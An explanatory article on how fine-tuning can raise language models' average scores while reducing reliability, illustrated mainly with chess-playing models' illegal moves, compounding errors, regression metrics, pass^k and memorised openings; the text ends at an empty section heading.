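# Fine-tuning that makes language models better on average but less reliable

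## What fine-tuning changes, and why skill and reliability are measured separately

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a narrower set of examples or rewards. Developers use it to make a general model better at one job, such as answering medical questions or playing chess, and they usually judge the result by an average score on that job. That average can rise even as the model makes mistakes more often in particular situations. For example, a model tuned on chess games might play twelve sound opening moves, then on move 31 try to move a knight that its opponent captured on move 19. That move is illegal, so the game cannot continue.

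Chess is a convenient place to study the problem because a program can check separately whether a move is legal and how good it is. An average that covers only move quality can leave out illegal moves entirely, such as an attempt to move a knight that has already been captured.

### What each training method rewards

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and produces text by using those probabilities to choose one token at a time. Fine-tuning changes the weights, the stored numbers from which the model computes the probabilities. The starting model is the model before fine-tuning.

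Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples. The developer supplies prompts $x$ with target answers $y$, and training lowers the loss $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives each target token. The loss depends only on these probabilities, so if the target move is bishop to c4, it doesn't matter whether the model puts the remaining probability on other good moves or on illegal ones. *CHSM8* (2026), a study of a chess model that follows prompts about playing style, tuned separate copies on the games of individual players. On 1,398 unseen games, the copies matched the player's actual move 55.5% of the time, against 54.6% for a single model prompted with the player's name, but the single model had a slightly lower (better) loss per move (2.957 against 2.982). Two measures of imitation can therefore rank models differently,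 and neither penalises an illegal move more than a legal one that the player did not choose.

During this training the model always continues from the example's text, but in use it continues from its own output. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), two chess-trained models were more likely to write legal moves when they continued from their own output, so this mismatch does not seem to explain their illegal moves. It made best-move prediction only slightly worse, by about 3% for Llama and under 1% for Pythia.

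Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. Older methods first trained a separate model to predict the preferences and then used its predictions as a reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that skips this step and trains on the pairs directly. Its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

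Here $y_w$ is the better answer, $y_l$ the worse one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen reference model (usually the starting model), and $\sigma$ a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference, a restraint that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes as implicit. Because DPO's loss depends on the gap between the two answers, it can fall while the better answer becomes less probable, provided the worse one loses probability faster. The loss also has no term for answers outside the pair, so if both moves in every pair are legal, nothing in it directly discourages illegal ones. The 2023 paper left open how DPO models would perform on inputs unlike their training data.

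Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward needs no example answers. The model generates its own, and a program called a verifier marks them. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used algorithm for this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers each question several times, and training compares each answer with its group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the version for right-or-wrong rewards:

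$$\hat{A}^i = \frac{R^i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where $R^i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose two answers out of eight are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes the right ones more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every value is zero and the question contributes nothing. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, the standard version also includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

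GRPO rewards only what the verifier checks. If the verifier accepts only a chess engine's top move, an illegal move and a slightly inferior one both score zero. *ChessArena* (2025), a test bed for language models that play chess, split the reward into 0.2 for a legal move and 0.8 for a top move, but the average reward fluctuated without a clear upward trend. The paper concludes that stable training requires also rewarding correct format, in a balance such as 0.1 for format, 0.3 for legality and 0.6 for a top move. *ChessArena* also set the penalty for drifting from the reference model to zero, so nothing in the objective kept the model near its starting point.

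This kind of training can produce real and broad gains. DeepSeekMath's model went from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and improved on every other benchmark in the comparison. But these figures are averages, so they do not show how many problems are regressions, meaning those that the starting model got right and the fine-tuned model gets wrong.

Any of these methods can use low-rank adapters, as in *LoRA* (2021), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to each layer. The product of these matrices adjusts what the layer computes. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this approach cut the number of trainable values by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three.

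### Chess notation and chess scores

A chess game has three loosely divided phases: the opening, in which both sides bring out their pieces; the middlegame, in which most of the fighting happens; and the endgame, in which few pieces remain. Opening positions recur in thousands of recorded games, so a model can play some moves from memory, but most games soon reach positions that appear in no database.

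Portable Game Notation (PGN) records a game as a list of moves, such as 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6. The moves are in standard algebraic notation (SAN), where Nf3 means that a knight goes to the square f3. Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN) instead describes a single position. The starting position looks like this:

`rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1`

The letters stand for pieces (lower case for Black), the digits count empty squares, and the remaining fields give the side to move, castling rights, a possible en passant capture and two move counters. A legal move list always leads to exactly one FEN string, as *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* points out, but finding that string requires replaying the moves. The captured knight's letter is absent from the FEN string, whereas the move list still contains all the knight's earlier moves, and the only sign that it is gone is a capture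 on the square where it stood.

The format of the prompt can decide whether training works at all. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) found that its models learned with SAN but did much worse with UCI, a notation that names the start and end squares (g1f3). The paper suggests this is because SAN is far more common in the text used to train language models. Its models also learned nothing meaningful until the prompt included a list of the legal moves. Choosing a move from a list is much easier than working out which moves are legal, so legality figures obtained with and without the list are not comparable.

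A legal move is one that the rules allow in the position on the board. Most of the rules are simple, but *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) lists the harder cases: pinned pieces, moves that expose the king to check, double check, promotion and en passant. The legal-move rate is the share of a model's proposed moves that are legal. Move quality is measured separately because a model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) describes a model, tuned from OpenLLaMA-3B on positions paired with an engine's best move, that produced a legal move 99.11% of the time at the first attempt. Another model, tuned from Qwen3-4B on puzzles, found the correct first move in 48.1% of them. These are different models on different tests, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Even with a 99.11% legal-move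 rate, the chance of at least one illegal move grows over a long game.

Chess engines such as Stockfish score positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Centipawn loss is the difference between the score after the best move and the score after the move played. For example, if the best move leaves a player 50 centipawns ahead and the chosen move leaves that player 30 behind, the loss is 80. An illegal move produces no position to score, so it has no centipawn loss. Anyone averaging the losses has to leave illegal moves out or make up a penalty for them.

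Elo ratings measure playing strength from game results. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent should score $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ points per game on average, counting a draw as half, which is about 0.76 for a lead of 200. CHSM8 measured its models this way against Stockfish and found that adding DPO to its single-player models made their ratings fall sharply, to between 1226 and 1374. A rating also depends on how the tester handles illegal moves. A model that forfeits the game on its first illegal move will earn a lower rating than the same model with three retries or with software that blocks illegal moves.

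### What reliability means

Reliability is how dependably a model does a task correctly and within the rules, across repeated runs and unfamiliar situations. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, broke the idea into four dimensions that recur in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering:

- Consistency: the system behaves the same way when it repeats the same task.
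- Robustness: performance holds up when conditions change, for instance when a tool fails or a user rewords a request.
- Predictability: the system's stated confidence matches its success, both on average and from task to task.
- Safety, in a narrow sense: the system rarely breaks explicit constraints, and little harm follows when it does.

The Princeton team released the work as a preprint in February 2026 and later revised it. They turned the dimensions into twelve metrics and applied them to agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a web browser or a booking database. The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers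 had found errors in 24. Each agent attempted every task five times, with random sampling switched off where the provider allowed it. The team also reworded each task five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, changed the format of data, and asked the agents to rate their own confidence afterwards.

Over those 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but reliability rose only a little. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, average accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability, scored from 0 to 1, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* profile lists 20.5% accuracy and a reliability of 0.70 on that benchmark for the early 2024 model, and its *GPT-5.5* profile lists 79.5% and 0.89. Reliability barely improved on GAIA's more open-ended tasks, where GPT-5.5 was no more reliable than its predecessors.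 Higher accuracy did not bring higher consistency either. In Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* ranking, the top agent solves 34.7% of the tasks, while the sixth-ranked agent solves 74.7%.

That ranking looks odd, but the way the metric works explains it. One component, outcome consistency, is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$ for each task, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1. The team designed its metrics to be independent of accuracy, and users can at least learn the limits of an agent that always fails the same tasks. But a chess model that made the same illegal move every time would also score 1, so consistency cannot replace a legal-move rate.

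The lag also looks smaller when improvement is measured as a share of the remaining shortfall from a perfect score. Between the two models on τ-bench, accuracy rose by 59 percentage points and reliability by 0.19, which removed 74% of the shortfall in accuracy and 63% of the shortfall in reliability. In *New Paper*, their essay on the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that reliability could still be improving quickly, since a straight line through the data reaches perfect reliability in three years. They doubt that the trend will stay linear, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. They also concede that the choice of metrics is partly subjective, though they fixed the list before running the experiments. The preprint had one outright mistake, a consistency formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results. The final version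 corrects it and blocks several ways agents could find GAIA's answers, and the general trend remains.

The study's main limitation for understanding fine-tuning is that it compares different released models, never one model before and after a given round of training. The companies also keep their training methods private. So although the study shows that skill and reliability can improve at different rates, it cannot show that fine-tuning is the reason.

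### Loss, lag and unevenness

A tuned model that looks unreliable may fit any of three patterns (the figures here are invented).

- Loss: reliability falls below the starting model. The legal-move rate was 97% before tuning and is 92% after it.
- Lag: reliability improves more slowly than skill. Puzzle accuracy doubles while the legal-move rate goes from 90% to 92%.
- Unevenness: reliability improves in some situations but not in others. The legal-move rate rises to 99% in openings and stays at 85% in endgames.

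Only a test of the starting model, on the same positions and with the same prompt, can establish that tuning reduced reliability. The model that moved a captured knight on move 31 may still be more reliable than its starting model, which could have broken the rules on move 8. In that case, tuning helped, but not enough. The agent study is evidence that reliability lagged behind skill.

*UniMaia* (2026), a study of steering chess models with written instructions, fine-tuned ChessGPT-base, a language model trained on chess text, to predict the next move. The tuned model performed strongly on a test of following named openings but did substantially worse on two other benchmarks. When it was used to process the written instructions in a larger system, overall performance was lower than with ChessGPT-base in the same role. Only the last comparison is with the starting model, so it counts as a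 loss, but it measures how well the system follows instructions, not how often it makes illegal moves.

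## How an average score can rise while fewer tasks succeed

A fine-tuned model can score higher on average and still finish fewer games, even if the measurements are correct. The average is calculated over individual moves or items, whereas finishing a game requires every move to be legal.

### Small error rates over long games

Take an invented model with a legal-move rate of 99%. Suppose its errors are independent, meaning that an illegal move on one turn makes an illegal move on another turn neither more nor less likely. Then the probability of a clean game, in which all $n$ of the model's moves are legal, is

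$$P(\text{clean}) = p^n$$

where $p$ is the legal-move rate. Over 40 moves this gives about 67%, and over 80 moves about 45%. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves the same formula for any task that succeeds only if every step does, and adds an upper bound of $e^{-\varepsilon n}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate per step.

Small differences per move therefore become large differences per game. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), a 16-layer model trained on chess games made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and an 8-layer model did so 99.6% of the time. If errors were independent, the models would get through 80 moves without an illegal one in 85% and 73% of games. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that improvements compound too. If $p$ is the legal-move rate, a model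 can make $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$ moves before its chance of having made no illegal move drops to one half. That is 69 moves at 99% and 138 at 99.5%, so tuning that lowered a model's rate from 99.5% to 99% would halve the number.

The weak part of the calculation is its assumption that errors are independent. The AI researcher Yann LeCun used the same formula in 2023 to argue that errors accumulate as language models write, token by token. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that the formula is accurate only if errors are independent, which is doubtful for models that look back over their own output. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* also found that accuracy per step changes over a long task, and that models may correct their mistakes. Correction helps little in a chess game that ends at the first illegal move, though a model that reasons before moving might catch the error in time.

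Errors may instead cluster in particular games. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the 99% model makes only legal moves in half its games, and that 98% of its moves are legal in the other half. Over 80 moves, it would finish about 60% of games without an illegal move, compared with 45% if errors were independent, because more of its errors fall in games that already contain one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independent compounding as a useful null model, not a confirmed law. It describes an alternative in which a run either goes fine or derails catastrophically, and nobody can yet reliably predict the trigger. So $p^n$ is a reasonable first estimate, but completed games have to be counted to know how many a model finishes.

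Allowing ten tries per move hides most of this. If half of a model's proposals are illegal and its tries are independent, all ten fail with a probability of about 0.1%, and the model gets through 40 moves in 96% of games. The 99% model gets through practically all of them. The completion rates are similar even though the first model proposes illegal moves fifty times as often. Extra tries barely help a model that keeps repeating the same illegal move, so a completion rate with retries also partly measures how much a model varies its answers. Counting only first attempts avoids both problems.

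A tool that lists legal moves has a similar effect. When *LLM CHESS* (2025) removed it, performance fell by almost 30% for Grok 3 Mini and almost 10% for o4-mini, both on their low settings.

### Test positions that do not match whole games

Legality can also vary by phase, and then the average depends on which positions the tester chose. In this invented example, most test positions come from openings, while most moves in a full game come later:

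| | Opening | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test positions | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Legal-move rate, starting model | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Legal-move rate, fine-tuned model | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| Model's moves in a full game | 10 | 15 | 25 |

The starting model averages 98% on the test. The fine-tuned model averages $0.6 \times 100 + 0.3 \times 99 + 0.1 \times 94 = 99.1\%$, so tuning seems to have removed more than half of the illegal moves. But over a full game of 50 moves, and again assuming independence, the starting model plays $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%, clean games. The fine-tuned model plays

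$$1.00^{10} \times 0.99^{15} \times 0.94^{25} \approx 18\%$$

The endgame makes up a tenth of the test positions but half of the moves in the game. Weighted to match the game, the fine-tuned model's average would be 96.7%, down from 98%.

The result also depends on how long the games last. In a game that ends after the middlegame, the fine-tuned model has an 86% chance of playing cleanly, compared with 60% for the starting model. Its chance stays higher through the first eight endgame moves and drops below the starting model's at the ninth. Two testers who used games of different lengths could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about which model is more reliable. The fine-tuned model's performance is uneven across the phases, and it is less likely than the starting model to play a full-length game cleanly.

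A tester can end up with such weights by accident, for example by cutting off every game at move 30. Taking positions from the model's own games has the same effect if illegal moves end many of those games before the endgame.

The same thing happens outside chess. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared successive versions of two model families on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 but did worse in physics, and Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 but did worse in law. Both comparisons are between released models, so they do not isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

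### Quality averaged over finished games

An illegal move has no centipawn loss, so many evaluations measure quality only over the games that reach a valid end. This is conditional quality, $Q$. Multiplying it by the completion rate, $C$, gives an overall score in which an unfinished game counts as zero:

$$S = C \times Q$$

The clemscore, used for a set of dialogue games, is a real score of this kind.

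Suppose a starting model completes 90% of its games, and those games have an average quality of 50 out of 100. If unfinished games count as zero, its overall score is 45. After tuning, it completes 70% of its games with an average quality of 70, for an overall score of 49. The overall score rises by four points, even though the share of unfinished games triples from 10% to 30%. At a completion rate of 70%, any average quality above about 64 gives the tuned model a higher overall score than the starting model.

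Some of the rise in quality may come from which games are left in the average. Suppose that, out of 100 games, the starting model finished 70 easy ones with an average quality of 60 and 20 hard ones with an average of 15, for an overall average of 50 across the 90 finished games. If tuning made the model fail all 20 hard games and changed nothing else, conditional quality would rise to 60. Only the remaining ten points, from 60 to 70, would reflect better play.

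The overall score is less vulnerable to this selection effect. If the model stopped finishing the hard games and nothing else changed, the score would fall from 45 to 42. It rises to 49 in the example because better play in the 70 easy games adds seven points, while losing the hard games removes only three. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether the user needs the hard games finished, which the overall score doesn't measure. Reporting the completion rate separately and comparing quality on the games that both models finished is more informative. In this example, quality on those games rises from 60 to 70.

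Dropping unfinished attempts can still make sense for some purposes. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied regressions between successive versions of a model and excluded answers that hit the length limit, because marking a cut-off answer as wrong would have distorted their labels. But if a newer model hits the limit more often than its predecessor, a comparison without those answers won't count those failures.

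### Fixes and regressions

Even when every attempt counts and the weights are right, a net gain can contain many new failures. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions before and after tuning (these numbers are invented too):

| | Fine-tuned model right | Fine-tuned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model right | 650 | 50 |
| Starting model wrong | 120 | 180 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 77%, the net result of 120 fixes and 50 regressions. The gain would be the same with 70 fixes and no regressions.

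Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced the term "negative flip" for a regression between two versions of an image classifier. Their negative flip rate is the share of all $N$ test items that flip from right to wrong:

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left(\hat{y}_i^{\text{old}} = y_i,\ \hat{y}_i^{\text{new}} \neq y_i\right)$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct answer, the two $\hat{y}_i$ are the models' answers, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. For the table, the rate is 5%. Sheng and Lu use the same name but divide by the number of items the old model got right, which gives 50 out of 700, or 7.1%. The compatibility score in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) is one minus that fraction, or 92.9%, which is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. Rates from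 different papers are comparable only if the denominators match.

Yan and colleagues showed that replacing a model can cause regressions even when accuracy stays the same. Two networks with the same architecture, trained from different random starting weights, both reached 78.3% accuracy but differed on 10.4% of the images. If the differences split evenly, replacing one network with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the images and correct errors on another 5.2%. A low regression rate alone doesn't show improvement, since an exact copy of the old model has no regressions and no fixes.

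*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) applied the measure to language models by fine-tuning several on standard language tasks and counting the flips when one replaced another. Moving from a smaller to a larger version of BERT, an early language model, raised accuracy on a question-matching task by 0.35 percentage points, but 2.82% of all items went from right to wrong, about eight times the gain. Changing only the random seed turned between 2.3% and 4.2% of items from right to wrong on four tasks. In *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022), regressions made up as many as three in ten of the new model's errors.

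Most of this work compares two finished models, so it gives little direct evidence of how tuning changes the model it starts from. In *FlipGuard*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) compare models before and after preference tuning. In one experiment, they used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to tune a model on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the tuned model had a win rate of 56.0% but gave a worse answer than its starting model on 24.1% of prompts. Such figures depend heavily on the judge. For a model tuned with DPO on another dataset, the rate of worse answers was 24.1% with Llama 3 70B as the judge, 39.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and 55.9% with a reward model.

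Users may mind a new failure more than an old one. In experiments from *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), people chose between accepting an AI system's recommendation and doing the task themselves at a cost, and they learned from experience when to trust the system. Updates that introduced new errors made the pair perform worse, even though the system itself was more accurate. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) propose also counting changes from one wrong answer to another, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake.

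Some apparent regressions are only noise, and separating them from real ones takes repeated runs and a statistical test. If both models have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, a single run of each will show a regression a quarter of the time, even though nothing has changed. Cacioli therefore ran every question ten times with random sampling. A single run without sampling missed 42% of the questions whose success rate had reliably changed, and flagged 25% of the unchanged ones as changed.

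### Success in every run or in any run

Repeated runs allow two opposite summaries. One counts a task as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeds, and the other only if all $k$ succeed. *PythonSaga* (2024) traces the first measure, pass@k, to a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) supplied the estimator now in common use. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced the second, pass^k, for customer-service agents, which have to handle the same request correctly every time. For a task with $n$ runs, of which $c$ succeed, the estimates are

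$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right] \qquad \text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $n$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}$ is the average over tasks. With eight successes in ten runs and $k = 2$, there are 45 possible pairs of runs. In 28 of them both runs succeed, so pass^2 is 62%. In only one do both fail, so pass@2 is 98%. For $k = 1$ both measures equal the ordinary average.

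The average score and pass^8 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a starting model always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half, so its average, pass@8 and pass^8 are all 50%. After tuning, it solves each task 70% of the time. The average rises to 70% and pass@8 to almost 100%, while pass^8 falls to $0.7^8$, or about 6%. The tuned model is much better for a user who can check eight answers and keep the best one, but much worse for a user who needs the same task done correctly eight times in a row.

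Yao and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of retail tasks on average but had a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%. It was much higher because the model solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever, just as clustered errors leave more clean games than $p^n$ predicts.

Both formulas need independent runs of the same task. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that set $n$ to the number of test cases applied to one program. In chess, the equivalent mistake would be treating the 40 moves of one game as 40 runs. Allowing ten tries per move, however, does amount to scoring each move by pass@10, so it makes a model that often breaks the rules look better than it is.

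Because pass^k is also an average over tasks, it can rise while the model becomes less reliable on some of them. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore compares repeated runs task by task.

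## Memorised openings

A chess-trained language model is probably most reliable in the opening, where it can play partly from memory. Good early play is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the game. The model can reproduce ten moves of theory (lines that strong players have analysed and recorded) without working out which moves are legal, and it may start making mistakes only when the opponent departs from those lines.

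### Why training favours openings

Every game starts from the same position, and players choose a few popular first moves far more often than the others, so many games share their opening sequences. Next-token training rewards a model for reproducing them. Take an invented training set in which 1,000 games begin 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6. White continues with 3. Bb5 in 500 of these games, with 3. Bc4 in 300 and with 3. d4 in 200. If each move is one token, the total loss on White's third move is

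$$-500 \log p(\text{Bb5}) - 300 \log p(\text{Bc4}) - 200 \log p(\text{d4})$$

The loss is lowest when the three probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%. A model can learn these probabilities by associating one fixed string of text with three continuations, so it doesn't need to represent where the bishop stands or how bishops move. Learning them also lowers the loss on 1,000 moves in each pass through the data, whereas memorising what follows a position that occurs in only one game lowers it on one move.

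Memorising openings helps less as games diverge. The rules allow 400 sequences after one move by each side and 197,281 after two. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, estimated how soon positions become new by simulating 50 games in which each side always played one of Stockfish's three best moves. They looked up every position in the Lichess Masters database, which holds more than 2.7 million games by strong players. New positions began to appear after about move nine, and coverage was lowest around move 30, with about 20 pieces left. It rose again from about move 49 only because they also counted every position with seven or fewer pieces as covered, since published tables give perfect play for all of them. Opening theory doesn't end at a fixed move, and some main lines run past move 30.

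When a position appears only once in the training data, a model can lower its loss there only by using patterns that hold across games, such as how knights move or when players usually recapture. Memorising openings therefore does not prevent a model from learning the rules. Repeated passes over a small dataset weaken the incentive to learn these patterns, though, because the model can then memorise individual games as well.

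### When the opponent leaves the known line

Recall often helps because most opening theory is sound. In one test position from the Ruy López, a very common opening, GPT-4o recommended the standard reply 3... a6, which lost only 13 centipawns by Stockfish's evaluation.

Once the opponent deviates, the game no longer matches any frequent training sequence, and the model's probabilities depend on which familiar sequences the new one resembles. The new sequence can closely resemble a familiar one but differ in a detail that makes the usual reply a mistake. In the London System, White opens 1. d4 and answers 1... d5 with 2. Bf4. If Black plays 1... e5 instead, 2. Bf4 is legal but loses the bishop to the pawn on e5.

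A stock reply can also become illegal. After 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 a6 4. Bxc6, Black usually recaptures with 4... dxc6. If White instead retreats with 4. Ba4, that reply is illegal because Black's own knight is still on c6. Both moves are well known, so a chess-trained model would probably handle them. But the same mismatch can arise at move 14, where no training game contains the right answer.

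In a position that Pleiss and colleagues created with random moves, White was winning, and GPT-3.5 recommended e4, one of the most common opening moves in chess. Here the move lost a piece and lowered White's evaluation by 713 centipawns. The error looks like misplaced recall, though a single answer cannot show why the model chose the move.

Once a game deviates from a known opening, nearly all of its later positions are new too, although a different order of moves can lead back to a known position.

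### GPT models on familiar and unfamiliar positions

Because AI companies do not publish their training data, Pleiss and colleagues used the game database to estimate how familiar a position would be. They built three sets of 500 positions:

- Book positions, each of which occurs in at least 1,000 games in the database.
- Random-move positions, which follow ten random legal moves by each side and do not appear in the database.
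- Random-placement positions, with both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

Each model received the position as a FEN string, without a list of legal moves, and had to recommend one move. The table gives the legal-move rate for each set, followed by the average centipawn loss of the legal moves.

| | Book | Random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37.2%, 54 | 17.6%, 394 | 4.2%, 749 |
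| GPT-4o | 85.6%, 36 | 72.0%, 325 | 32.4%, 535 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 97.0%, 26 | 79.0%, 292 | 35.0%, 537 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 100%, 9 | 100%, 70 | 87.6%, 186 |

These figures use moves written as start and end squares. The main analysis used standard algebraic notation and found the same pattern. In random-placement positions, even the legal moves of the first three configurations were no better than random legal moves. Two other companies' models, at their lowest reasoning settings, followed the same gradient. Google's Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 0.2% of book positions, 8.2% of random-move positions and 51.6% of random-placement positions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%, though the last figure drops to 54.3% without the many answers that hit a length limit.

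Progress from GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was uneven. With each illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000 centipawns, the average loss fell by 70% in book positions, 11% in random-move positions and 6% in random-placement positions. But GPT-5 played a larger share of legal moves in all three sets, so the uneven progress is not a loss of reliability. The study also compares released general models, not one model before and after tuning, so it does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

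The random-placement results are also partly due to check. The side to move was in check in 54% of these positions, compared with 0.4% of book positions, and a player in check has few legal replies. Positions with check accounted for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves in the random-placement set, depending on the model. The gradient was smaller but still present when there was no check. GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7% in random-move positions to 51.7% in random-placement ones.

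For openings, the more useful comparison is between book and random-move positions. Both have nearly all the pieces on the board, and check is rare in both (3.4% of random-move positions). GPT-5 with minimal reasoning still fell from 97% legal moves in book positions to 79% in random-move positions. The rules for legal moves are the same in both, but the difference in move quality is harder to interpret because random moves leave pieces undefended and kings exposed, which makes an ordinary mistake more damaging.

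Pleiss and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memorised knowledge. They point out that GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens per book position and 17,000 per random-placement position, yet improved less per token in the unfamiliar positions. However, harder positions may simply need more calculation. In random-move positions, moderate reasoning eliminated illegal moves and cut the average loss by 85%, compared with 77% in book positions. Better retrieval does not easily explain this, because the database does not contain the random-move positions.

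### KinGPT and pattern matching

High scores on chess puzzles might also come from recall. *Generalization or Memorization?* examines this using KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter model that reads text character by character and was trained only on positions paired with the best move. If such a small, narrow model does well on a benchmark, a larger model's success on it is poor evidence that the larger model understands chess more broadly.

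The table compares KinGPT's three variants with ChessGPT-base, which has 3 billion parameters, and RedPajama-3B, the general model that ChessGPT's developers started from. The test used 300 puzzles that end in checkmate within one to three moves, and each model had one attempt per position.

| | Chess training data | Best move found | Legal-move rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KinGPT, puzzles | 13.3 million puzzle positions | 81.7% | 98.5% |
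| KinGPT, self-play | 54,681 positions from engine games | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| KinGPT, both | 13.4 million positions | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| ChessGPT-base | Games, puzzles and chess websites | 27.9% | 83.7% |
| RedPajama-3B | None specifically | 1.2% | 19.3% |

The combined variant also beat C1-4B, the puzzle model tuned from Qwen3-4B, by 70.3% to 53.6% on first moves across 20 puzzle themes. That comparison is rougher, because the two models were tested on different samples of puzzles, and the paper elsewhere gives C1-4B's average as 48.1%.

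The last two rows also compare RedPajama-3B before and after training on chess. Training raised its legal-move rate by 64 percentage points and its accuracy by 27, so skill and legality improved together on these puzzles.

The paper concludes that pattern matching largely explains the benchmark success of chess-trained language models. Its results show that a model can score well on puzzles without being large or able to explain its moves. But two models can reach the same score in different ways, so KinGPT's success does not show how ChessGPT or C1-4B choose their moves.

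The puzzle variant of KinGPT could not have solved the test positions by recalling them exactly, because its training set excluded them all. The training set may still contain near copies, since moving one irrelevant pawn is enough to make a position count as different. Even so, to apply a familiar checkmate in a new position, a model has to respond to the pieces that block or defend, and chess players would call that skill. "Pattern matching" covers both this skill and the recall of near copies. The paper does not report how accuracy changes with distance from the most similar training position, which would help to separate the two.

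The self-play variant is the closest to a model that has memorised games and fails on other positions. It was trained on 1,050 games between versions of Stockfish, then made illegal moves in more than 70% of the puzzle positions. The paper cites the gap between variants as evidence that the kind of position in the training data is a dominant factor in whether moves are legal. The amount of data is an equally plausible explanation, since the puzzle variant was trained on 244 times as many positions.

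Repetition may also matter. At roughly 65 characters per example, the self-play variant's 25 billion training characters equal about 7,000 passes over the same small set, compared with nearly 600 for the puzzle variant. So much repetition is ideal for memorising examples. The paper tests the self-play variant only on puzzles. Testing it on positions from new self-play games would show whether it had learned to play such positions or only memorised its training set. The paper also notes that the result is not direct evidence against ChessLLM, which was tuned from OpenLLaMA-3B on far more game positions.

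### Opening skill that did not carry over

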